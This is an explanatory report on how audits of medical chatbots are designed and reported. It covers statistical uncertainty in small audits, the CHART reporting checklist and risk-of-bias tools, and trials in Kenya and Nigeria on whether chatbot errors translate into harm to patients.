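Answers about the same case tend to be alike, so they carry less information than answers about different cases. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, accounts for this, where *m* is here the number of answers per case. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if answers about the same case are no more alike than answers about different cases, and 1 if the answers within each case are identical. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

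The 52% under-triage rate in the ChatGPT Health test came from 33 failures in 64 answers, with 16 answers to each of four vignettes. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval treats the 64 answers as independent and gives a range of about 39% to 64%. If the correlation between answers to the same vignette (ρ) is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10, which reduces the effective sample size to about 6 and widens the interval to about 13% to 90%.

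The value 0.6 is close to what the data suggest. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues gives the number of failures for each vignette: 13 and 15 out of 16 for the two asthma versions, and 5 and 0 for the two diabetes versions. An analysis of variance compares the spread between vignettes (a mean square of 3.057) with the spread within them (0.114):

ρ = (3.057 − 0.114) / (3.057 + 15 × 0.114) ≈ 0.62

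With this value the interval is about 12% to 91%. Even that is rough, because four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well. Treating the four failure rates as four data points, with the larger multiplier that such a small sample requires, gives an interval that extends below 0% and above 100%, so it excludes no possible failure rate. The four vignettes also describe only two patients. The team sent each variant only once, so ρ reflects the changes in race, gender and other details as well as run-to-run variation.

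Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty about emergencies in general, because its calculation treats the four vignettes as a random sample of all emergencies.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real results from maths and coding benchmarks. When 100 maths problems came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

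A common remedy is to resample whole groups of related questions, but it fails when there are very few groups. In the most extreme case Qiu tried, all 40 coding tasks came from a single source, and the resampled intervals never contained the true score. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating ρ from other data. Medical researchers could do the same if earlier audits published their results case by case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the usual formula when there are fewer than a few hundred questions, even if the questions are unrelated.

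### When an audit finds no failures

A chatbot that passes an audit without a failure may still fail sometimes. If it fails at rate *p*, the chance of 250 independent answers without a failure is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so an audit of this size cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives roughly the same limit. The limit does not apply to 250 answers to the same five questions, because those answers could all miss the same fault.

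A small rerun can miss a real fault. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time has a 36% chance of giving 20 safe answers in a row (0.95²⁰), so a company that cannot reproduce a reported failure in 20 tries has not refuted it. A screenshot of one bad answer does not show that the fault is common, because the person who posted it may have tried many times.

None of the four chatbots Illingworth tested recommended sodium bromide in place of salt, but this is also weak evidence of safety. Assuming one try each, all four would answer safely 81% of the time even if every chatbot made the mistake in 5% of its replies.

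### What a repeatable audit must archive

Outsiders cannot save a copy of ChatGPT, but they can save almost everything else.

| What to archive | Why a later team needs it |
|---|---|
| Every message exactly as sent, including instructions and any follow-up turns | Small changes in wording or format can change the advice |
| Access mode, type of account, country, and settings for memory and web search | The app and the API can give different answers |
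| Model name requested, version reported by the server, and time of each answer | An alias may lead to a different version later |
| Temperature, seed, reasoning setting and length limit, where visible | These affect both the answers and how much they vary |
| Every full answer, with refusals and failed requests marked separately | Others can apply their own definition of failure |
| Copies of the webpages cited | Pages change, and the next run may cite others |
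| The reference standard, each grader's original grades, and the version and instructions of any LLM judge | A second round of grading may give different results |
| Analysis code and a list of which answers belong to which case | Without the groups, nobody can calculate the design effect |

If a system also takes actions, such as ordering a test, the archive should include each action and its details. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), the earlier medical repeatability studies it reviewed scored only single answers, such as a triage level or a summary. Two runs could end with the same summary after ordering different tests.

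Questions kept secret to prevent contamination cannot go into a public archive. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 prompts. A medical team could ask an independent body to hold the private questions and run them for others.

Researchers still can't see the hidden instructions, so Pu and colleagues want regulators to require research access that reproduces the consumer product. Until then, a team can reduce the problem by collecting all its answers within a few days and asking the same small set of questions at the start and end. If those answers shift by more than the usual run-to-run variation, the product probably changed during the test.

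It also helps to run the same questions on an open-weight model whose files the team has saved. If a new version of ChatGPT scores better six months later and the saved model's score has stayed the same, the improvement is unlikely to come from a change in the grading. If both scores have risen by the same amount, the grading is the more likely explanation.

The team should test the old and new versions on the same questions and calculate the difference in score on each one, as Miller recommends. A question that is hard for one version is often hard for the other, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated improvement. The team should also decide before the rerun how large a difference would count as a real change. Otherwise, people can attribute the same difference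 to chance or call it a failure to replicate, depending on whether they liked the first result.

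## What do reporting guidelines for chatbot studies require, and do they help?

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a study must disclose so that readers can judge and repeat it. The main one for audits of medical chatbots is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, published in August 2025. It covers most of what a reader needs to know about an audit, but nobody seems to have measured whether papers that cite it report more than other papers.

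### What early studies left out

CHART grew out of *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), a review that searched three databases in October 2023 and found 137 studies of chatbots' health advice. According to the abstract, 99.3% of them tested closed models and gave too little information to identify the model. This combines two separate findings with the same percentage. In the full review, 136 studies tested closed models, whose files outsiders cannot download, and only one study fully described the version it tested.

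Among the other papers, 59 identified the model as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 54 gave the dates when the chatbot was questioned. A reader who has both details can work out roughly which version was tested.

Most of the studies used a subjective standard of correctness (64.5% according to the abstract; 89 studies, or 65.0%, in the full table). In these studies, the researchers judged the answers by their own opinion and cited no source. Only 21 studies used clinical guidelines. A specialist's opinion may well be right, but readers can't look it up or tell whether another specialist would have called the same answer dangerous.

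About two-thirds of the papers included all their prompts, but fewer than half included all the chatbot's answers. Only 12% reported blinding the graders, and three studies repeated their questions to check whether the results were consistent.

Radiology papers published up to the end of 2024 had similar gaps. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that 35.8% of these papers gave the date the team ran the model, and 22.8% reported how many times the team asked each question.

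### Who wrote CHART

The CHART Collaborative (2025) drew up 120 candidate items for its *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* from the review of 137 studies. It invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, journal editors, AI researchers and patients, to vote on the items in two rounds, and 531 took part in both. The vote was a Delphi process, in which voters in the second round could see the results and comments from the first. A panel of 48 then settled the list in three online meetings totalling 12 hours.

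Researchers who had written chatbot studies tested the draft guideline on published papers and suggested small changes. The final version has 12 items, divided into 39 subitems. Six journals published it at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025), an entry in a library of such checklists.

This process shows that many experts agree on what authors should disclose. The trial run checked whether the items were clear and appropriate, but not whether a second team could repeat a study from the resulting paper.

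### What the items let readers check

| Item | What authors must report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title and abstract | That the study assesses a chatbot's health advice or evidence summaries | Whether the study is relevant |
| 2. Introduction | Background, aims, audience and outcomes | Whether the results answer the original question |
| 3. Model identifiers | Name, version, date of release or update, open or closed | Whether two papers tested the same system |
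| 4. Model details | Whether the team adapted the model, and how | Whether the results apply to the ordinary product |
| 5. Prompts | Full text, sources, and who developed them and how | Whether the wording steered the chatbot |
| 6. Queries | Access route, dates, place, use of separate chats, every answer | Whether an update or an earlier question could have affected the answers |
| 7. Grading | Reference standard, the graders and whether they were blinded | Whether other experts would accept the grades |
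| 8. Sample size | How the team chose it | Whether the study could have found a rare failure |
| 9. Analysis | Statistical methods and any test of repeatability | Whether chance could explain the differences |
| 10. Results | Agreement with the reference standard, types of error, harmful answers | How serious the errors were |
| 11. Discussion | Other evidence, strengths, limitations, implications | Whether the conclusions go too far |
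| 12. Open science | Conflicts of interest, funding, ethics, protocol, data and code | Whether the plan changed, and whether the figures are right |

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot told a man with chest pain to wait two days. The full prompt might show that the researchers had limited the reply to 20 words. The account of how they developed the prompt might show that they tried five wordings and kept the one that produced the worst advice. The date and the chatbot's version would help a reader work out whether it answered before or after an update.

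The checklist is less thorough about settings. No subitem names temperature, memory or web search, which can all affect the answers. A longer companion paper in the *BMJ* explains each item, but a team working from the checklist alone could leave these settings out. CHART also doesn't require researchers to ask a question more than once. Its accompanying diagram has a space for the number of repeat queries, but authors can enter zero.

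If the reference standard is a published guideline, a reader can check whether the graders applied it correctly. Item 10 requires authors to explain how wrong answers differed from the reference standard and to report any evaluation of whether answers were harmful, biased or misleading. This helps readers distinguish an incomplete answer from one that could kill someone. But the item does not mention harmful omissions, the main source of severe errors in NOHARM's first version, so a team could complete it after looking only for bad advice.

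CHART requires authors to provide a protocol but not to preregister it, so readers may be unable to tell whether the team wrote it before seeing the results.

### Applying the checklist to a 2026 study

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed CHART in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice about vitamin D deficiency in children. They asked five chatbots 44 questions that parents might have, putting each question to each chatbot once. Five health professionals graded the 220 answers and judged 20 (9.1%) unsafe.

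The paper covers much of the checklist well. It names the models and reports that the team asked every question in Suzhou, China, between 10 and 15 May 2026, through the ordinary user interfaces, in a new chat each time. The reference standard came from published guidelines. The graders saw the answers in random order, without the chatbots' names.

These details reveal weaknesses that readers couldn't see from the 9.1% figure alone. Before each question, the researchers told the chatbots to "clearly state when medical evaluation or urgent care is needed", which few worried parents would type. An answer could be rated unsafe for leaving out urgent-care advice, so the instruction probably made the chatbots look safer than they are in normal use. Only one of the 44 questions was in the emergency care category.

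The description of the errors is just as useful. Recurring errors in the unsafe answers included blaming vague symptoms on vitamin D deficiency and recommending tests too broadly. Both can cause harm, but readers who saw only the word "unsafe" would probably imagine something worse.

The team did not record what time each chatbot answered, whether the accounts were free or paid, or whether memory was on. They also could not confirm which variant of DeepSeek V4 they had used. Doubao's latest update came on 15 May, the last day of testing, so its answers may come from two versions.

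The ranking is also uncertain. ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers and Doubao gave six, and a second run could easily change the order. Shi and colleagues call their results a "single-run, time-specific snapshot".

A checklist can prompt authors to admit that they didn't log a setting, but it can't recover that setting. The CHART Collaborative suggests using the checklist early in the writing of a study, when the chats may already be over. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* reports that its authors completed the checklist before collecting any data. They could not have filled in the results by then, but they would have known what to record.

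### When "N/A" counts as an answer

In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) compared the chatbots' evidence summaries with ones written by information scientists, who are trained medical librarians. Their completed checklist, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, lists the page that covers each item, but the entry for "Provide a study protocol" is only "N/A".

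Any study can have a protocol, so this could mean that the team never wrote one, wrote one but didn't publish it, or thought that only clinical trials needed one. An editor who checks that every box is filled in would accept the form, but readers still don't know whether the team changed its plan after seeing the results.

*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of advice on bacterial vaginosis, is more informative. It states that the team did not register a protocol but settled its methods before formally scoring the answers. This does not establish whether the researchers had already read the answers when they settled the methods.

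The librarians' checklist also has "N/A" for the reference standard, but here with a reason. Blasingame and colleagues did not want to treat the librarians' summaries as correct because no clinician had reviewed them. That was sensible, and readers can see from it that the study measured agreement with the summaries rather than accuracy. Of the 225 chatbot answers, 20.9% agreed fully and 78.7% agreed partly.

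A page number in a checklist can also hide a weakness in the study. For whether the graders were blinded, the checklist gives two page numbers. The paper reports that the graders worked in pairs without blinding, and that one member of each pair had written the summary used for comparison. This fully satisfies CHART, which only requires authors to state whether they blinded the graders.

### Complete reporting and sound design

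The CHART Collaborative says that CHART is not a tool for appraising quality. A study of advice on mouth ulcers, *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, similarly states that it used CHART to make its reporting clearer and did not treat the completed checklist as validation of its method.

Judging a study's design requires a different tool, one that assesses risk of bias, the chance that the study's methods distorted its result. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents one for studies in which people grade an LLM's answers. It covers the questions, reference answers, LLM's answers, graders and outcomes, and readers rate each part's risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

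On this scale, the librarians' grading would probably count as high risk, even though the paper describes it openly. If the paper had included no information about blinding, the right rating would have been "unclear", which Ye and colleagues use when information is missing or inadequate.

Other reviewers do not always separate poor reporting from poor methods. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a review of 216 studies in which LLMs summarised medical text. The review found that 98% cited no reporting standard and 89% had a high risk of bias, mainly because they poorly documented their prompts, model versions and evaluation methods. Under the Alberta tool's rules, many of these studies would be rated "unclear" instead. The 89% figure may therefore reflect poor reporting more than poor methods.

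The Alberta tool still needs more testing. Four physicians tried it on 16 studies, and the two who rated each study agreed on 86.1% of ratings (kappa 0.70). They agreed much less about how researchers had selected the LLM's answers (kappa 0.30), which matters because a team could ask a question several times and keep the answer it preferred. The tool also doesn't cover audits that rely entirely on an LLM judge.

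### Which tool fits which study

*Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found 46 tools for clinical studies of AI in a search up to April 2024. Of these, 26 were for reporting and only two were specifically for risk of bias. The choice between them depends mainly on the study's design.

| Task | Tool |
|---|---|
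| Reporting an audit of a chatbot's health advice, such as the ChatGPT Health test | CHART |
| Reporting other medical research on LLMs, such as drafting radiology reports | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Reporting the first small-scale use of an AI decision aid in real care | DECIDE-AI |
| Reporting a randomised trial of an AI tool, such as the Kenyan trial | CONSORT-AI (SPIRIT-AI for the protocol) |
| Judging risk of bias when people grade an LLM's answers | The Alberta tool |
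| Judging risk of bias in a randomised trial | RoB 2 |
| Judging risk of bias in a study of a model that predicts disease | PROBAST-AI |

The CHART Collaborative advises researchers reporting randomised trials, or studies that follow patients over time, to use CHART alongside the reporting guideline for their type of study. CHART was not written for these designs, and the advice applies until it has extensions for them.

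Authors can also fill CHART's gaps with items from other guidelines. The radiology reviewers used TRIPOD-LLM and a shorter checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, to check whether teams reported temperature settings and how many times they had asked each question.

Some reviewers make their own checklist instead. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, for example, applies one to 38 studies of chatbots for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Its checklist includes memory and safety guardrails, which are useful additions. But when every review uses a different checklist, nobody can tell whether reporting is improving across the field.

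### Do authors follow the guidelines?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of how closely papers follow CHART, but some authors do use it. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* and *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition, both come with a completed checklist. They also measure much the same qualities as the vitamin D study, so teams may be using earlier CHART papers as templates. But authors fill in the checklists themselves, and a completed one can leave out important information, as the "N/A" for the protocol shows.

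The CHART Collaborative expects reporting to improve because it did after earlier guidelines. But in the radiology review, after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024, the share of papers giving the exact model version barely changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share giving full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%.

Reporting remained poor in the later group, but this doesn't show that TRIPOD-LLM failed. That group covers only about five months, and many of its studies must have ended before the guideline existed.

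*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used TRIPOD-LLM to assess 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most described their background and aims adequately, but they often omitted prompt details and seldom shared code, both of which another team would need to repeat the work.

CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, dates from 1996, so authors have had much longer to adopt it. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three LLMs scored the same 20 published trials. Average compliance was 80.8% when scored by ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored at least 15 of the trials below 90%.

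This suggests that even an established guideline leaves gaps in reporting. But the three averages differ by up to 26 percentage points for the same papers, so an adherence rate may depend heavily on who or what scores them. Anyone who uses an LLM to measure adherence to CHART should first check its ratings against those of trained people.

A good test of CHART would compare studies planned before and after August 2025, in journals that require the checklist and journals that don't. Raters would need to read what authors wrote for each item, so that they don't count an unexplained "N/A" as a reported protocol.

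### Is a checklist too slow for this field?

The researchers announced the CHART checklist in December 2023 and published it 20 months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, but the studies behind the checklist had mostly tested ChatGPT in its first year. A critic could reasonably say that any guideline made this way will be written for the previous generation of chatbots.

The University of New South Wales, where one of CHART's authors works, published *A new guide to designing reporting and appraising studies of AI Chatbots* (2025), which calls CHART "technology-agnostic" and says the checklist will remain useful as LLMs give way to models that also handle images. This is mostly right, because readers will need to know who graded the answers, and against what standard, whatever kind of model produced them.

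In the published guideline, the CHART Collaborative warns that the checklist may not fully apply to models that handle several types of data, since the group developed it for studies of LLMs. New product features could also cause problems, even when the underlying model is familiar. Auditors might complete all 39 subitems without reporting whether the chatbot had access to the user's medical records.

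The group plans to update individual items without redoing the whole checklist. Its steering group committed to meeting every six months until 2026, and at least 90% of a standing panel of 14 experts must agree to any change. The group is due to reconsider its timetable by the end of 2026.

The checklist need not delay an urgent audit much, because logging dates and settings takes little time compared with having five people grade 220 answers. A completed checklist may be most useful with a preprint, because no reviewer has yet asked the authors for missing details.

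## Do errors found in tests predict harm to patients?

Even an audit that covers every item on the CHART checklist describes only a chatbot's answers, which do not harm patients by themselves. The audit's error rate is a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of patient outcomes such as recovery, hospital admission and death because it is quicker and cheaper to collect.

Surrogate measures have badly misled doctors before. In the 1980s, many heart attack survivors took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. But the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

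Errors in tests of medical AI seem to predict harm poorly. Most errors probably injure nobody, and people can make a bad choice even after a chatbot has named the right condition.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

The chatbot's advice to see a doctor within two days can injure the man with chest pain only if he asks the question in real life, believes the reply and stays at home, and nobody corrects him in time. He must also be someone who would have done better without the chatbot, because if he would have waited that long anyway, the advice left him no worse off.

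Suppose 1,000 people with heart attacks ask a chatbot what to do, and it wrongly tells 100 of them to wait. Sixty believe it and stay at home. Of these, 25 still get to hospital in time because their pain worsens or a relative becomes alarmed, and 20 of the other 35 would have waited without a chatbot too. The bad advice therefore leaves 15 people worse off. But the chatbot also tells 900 people to go to hospital, and if this persuades 40 who would otherwise have stayed at home, it does more good than harm. An audit would find a 10% failure rate, and it could find the same rate for a chatbot that helped nobody.

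Some of these steps are easier to study than others. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (2025) analyzes 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom-checker website. It records what users said they intended to do next, but people don't always do what they intend. A study by Cotte and colleagues looked at the care people actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that the symptom checker made their use of healthcare more appropriate.

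Correction is harder to observe because it often happens in a doctor's office, out of the chatbot company's sight. *More than Decision Support* (2026) asked people who had consulted both a chatbot and a doctor to submit the chat and describe how the two sets of advice differed. Records like these could show how often a doctor catches a chatbot's mistake, but they exclude anyone who never sees a doctor.

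### What people do with a good answer

The Oxford volunteer study is the best evidence on the first few steps. Bean and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The 1,298 volunteers then said which conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

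When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Volunteers using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so the drop from 95% partly reflects what volunteers left out or how the models interpreted their messages. A larger drop came between the conversation and the volunteer's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and volunteers were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

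Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user added more later in just seven of those. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice: one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One volunteer deliberately held back symptoms to test the model's suggestions, while another trusted it because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

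Naming a condition is a surrogate measure, since someone who goes straight to hospital doesn't need to know the word "subarachnoid". The models alone chose the correct action 56.3% of the time and people using them under 44.2%, a much smaller gap than for naming conditions, and the chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group. The headline figures of 95% and 34% for naming conditions therefore exaggerate how much safety people lost by using a chatbot, though the study provides no evidence that they gained any.

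### Why easier tests missed this

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted the volunteers' results. They gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

They also replaced the volunteers with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real volunteers did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas the volunteers' choices varied. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the volunteers' scores, so a company that used simulated patients to find its riskiest topics would probably have picked the wrong ones.

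*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history was cut from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases in which a model indicated that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A doctor would be expected to ask more questions. The result is worrying if real patients give as little information, but the test cannot show whether they do. The lead author works for the company Atman Labs.

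*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after the hardest work is done, when somebody has already put the patient's problem into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors could reach the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history in 66 cases. A vignette already contains that history, so the chatbot doesn't have to get it from the patient.

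The Oxford study used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the study with them. The volunteers were also pretending to be ill, and real patients might do better or worse.

### When a clinician stands in between

Clinicians don't always reject a tool's bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in mid-2024. The AI tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and more than half of these recommendations (67) ended up in the final notes.

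The tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's own first notes in 118 cases. Sivanathan and colleagues report that a follow-up review found no patient injured by the harmful advice. Zero injuries in 67 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, but it still suggests that most advice experts call harmful does no visible damage in this setting.

### AI Consult looks good on paper

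Penda Health, the Nairobi company that owns the clinics, has since tested a newer version of the tool, AI Consult, on a much larger scale. AI Consult runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinical officer (a clinician with a three-year diploma) fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge.

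The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in July 2025. It reports on 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, and physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

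OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Blinding limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the ratings. A bigger weakness is that the raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). The tool also looked considerably better when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the records, with a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors compared with 12.7% by the physicians' ratings.

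The preprint's figures also suggest that errors are only loosely related to illness. They imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of the group without AI and 3.8% of the group with it said they were not feeling better. That difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Even so, if treatment errors commonly kept people ill, far more patients should have said they were not feeling better.

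Most of these patients had infections or other common complaints, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does. Harm from a missed case of high blood pressure may also take years to appear, so a call after eight days can't detect it.

### The trial counted patients

Agweyu and colleagues designed the Kenyan trial to measure patients' health more carefully. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers who had been randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants who didn't know the assignments phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

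The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or dying. It also included inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses, so it was not purely a measure of health.

An expert panel again preferred the records from the AI group. The odds that the panel rated a diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it, and the odds for treatment plans were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

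One reason may be that clinicians often didn't take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 19.5% completely and ignored 23.2%. During the earlier study, Penda had coached its clinicians and shown them how they compared with colleagues. This cut the share of visits that ended with a red alert still active from 35–40% to 20%.

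The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult, which would weaken the comparison. The trial started four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the control group may have just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned to avoid red alerts over time, and those habits may have lasted into the trial.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

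The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI than without it, giving an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio is 0.77. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in two groups, and here a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI.

The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The trial randomised officers, who saw different numbers of patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but under 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics can have a higher overall failure rate even if AI helps.

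An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis adjusts for both clinic and officer, so it mostly compares patients treated in the same place.

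The paper doesn't list failures by clinic, so readers can't confirm from it that this happened. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favour AI, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across all clinics, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

The adjusted figure is the better one to quote, but the model behind it had fewer than two failures per officer. The AI group also lost 61 patients to follow-up, compared with 29 in the control group. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few sick people among the missing patients could noticeably change the result.

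### What the trial can rule out

The 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures are rare, this corresponds to roughly a 45% reduction to an 8% increase in the risk of failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the absolute difference as between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

Researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and the interval just about excludes an effect that large. It also makes a big increase in failures unlikely, but a moderate benefit remains quite possible. The central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be about 2,000 fewer a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The lack of a significant difference is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the tool does nothing.

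The trial provides very little evidence about rare, serious harm. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without were hospitalised or died, and the interval for that comparison ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. The paper's abstract describes the AI assistance as "safe", but its discussion states that the lack of a difference should not be treated as evidence of equal safety. That caution is correct, because detecting modest effects on such events could take more than 100,000 patients, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

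### Better notes may not mean better care

That press release reports improved decisions in its headline. The evidence comes from people reading records, and a study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt that readers can tell from records whether decisions improved.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after seeing an LLM's comments. A physician examined the same patients separately and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections. For ethical reasons, only the physician's own plan affected treatment.

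The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and the laboratory results were mixed. After the LLM's advice, workers ordered fewer tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more that would have come back negative for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more disease.

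A reader can check whether a plan fits the symptoms in the note. But if the health worker never asked about a fever, the note can be consistent and still wrong, and the LLM works from the same incomplete note. The LLM's recommendations were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices as towards them. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

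The Nigerian study is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its health workers had less training than Kenya's clinical officers. The Kenyan panel may have detected real improvements that the Nigerian tool didn't produce. Still, the Kenyan trial's antibiotic figures are consistent with the Nigerian results. Among patients with a fever, appropriate decisions to give or withhold antibiotics were no more common with AI (42%) than without it (46%), although these groups were small.

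### Injuries without a denominator

Unlike tests, case reports start with a patient who has already been harmed. The man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT is a rare case in which almost every step from the chat to the harm is known. He acted for three months on what he took from the chat, nobody corrected him, and without it he would presumably have kept using ordinary salt.

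In most cases, the link between a chatbot's error and harm to a patient is less clear. The lawsuit over a missed blood clot in a user's lungs alleges that ChatGPT failed to recommend immediate care. A court would have to decide whether it did, and also consider what the man would have done without the chatbot. Incident databases mix proven injuries with weaker evidence, such as the OECD monitor's entry on the ChatGPT Health test, which involved no patients.

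None of these sources can be used to calculate a rate of harm, because we don't know how many people asked a similar question. Every day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question, and one question in a million led to a serious injury, there would be 40 serious injuries a day. At one in a billion, there would be about 15 a year. A handful of published cases is consistent with both rates, because no one knows what share of injuries gets reported.

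The Danish psychiatric records can't give a rate of harm among chatbot users, because the number of patients in the service is known but the number who used chatbots is not. Penda comes closer to having such a rate, since it knows how many visits took place with AI Consult and any of its staff can file a safety report. Across roughly 20,000 such visits, Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. This is a minimum count, because staff had to notice the harm and connect it to the visit.

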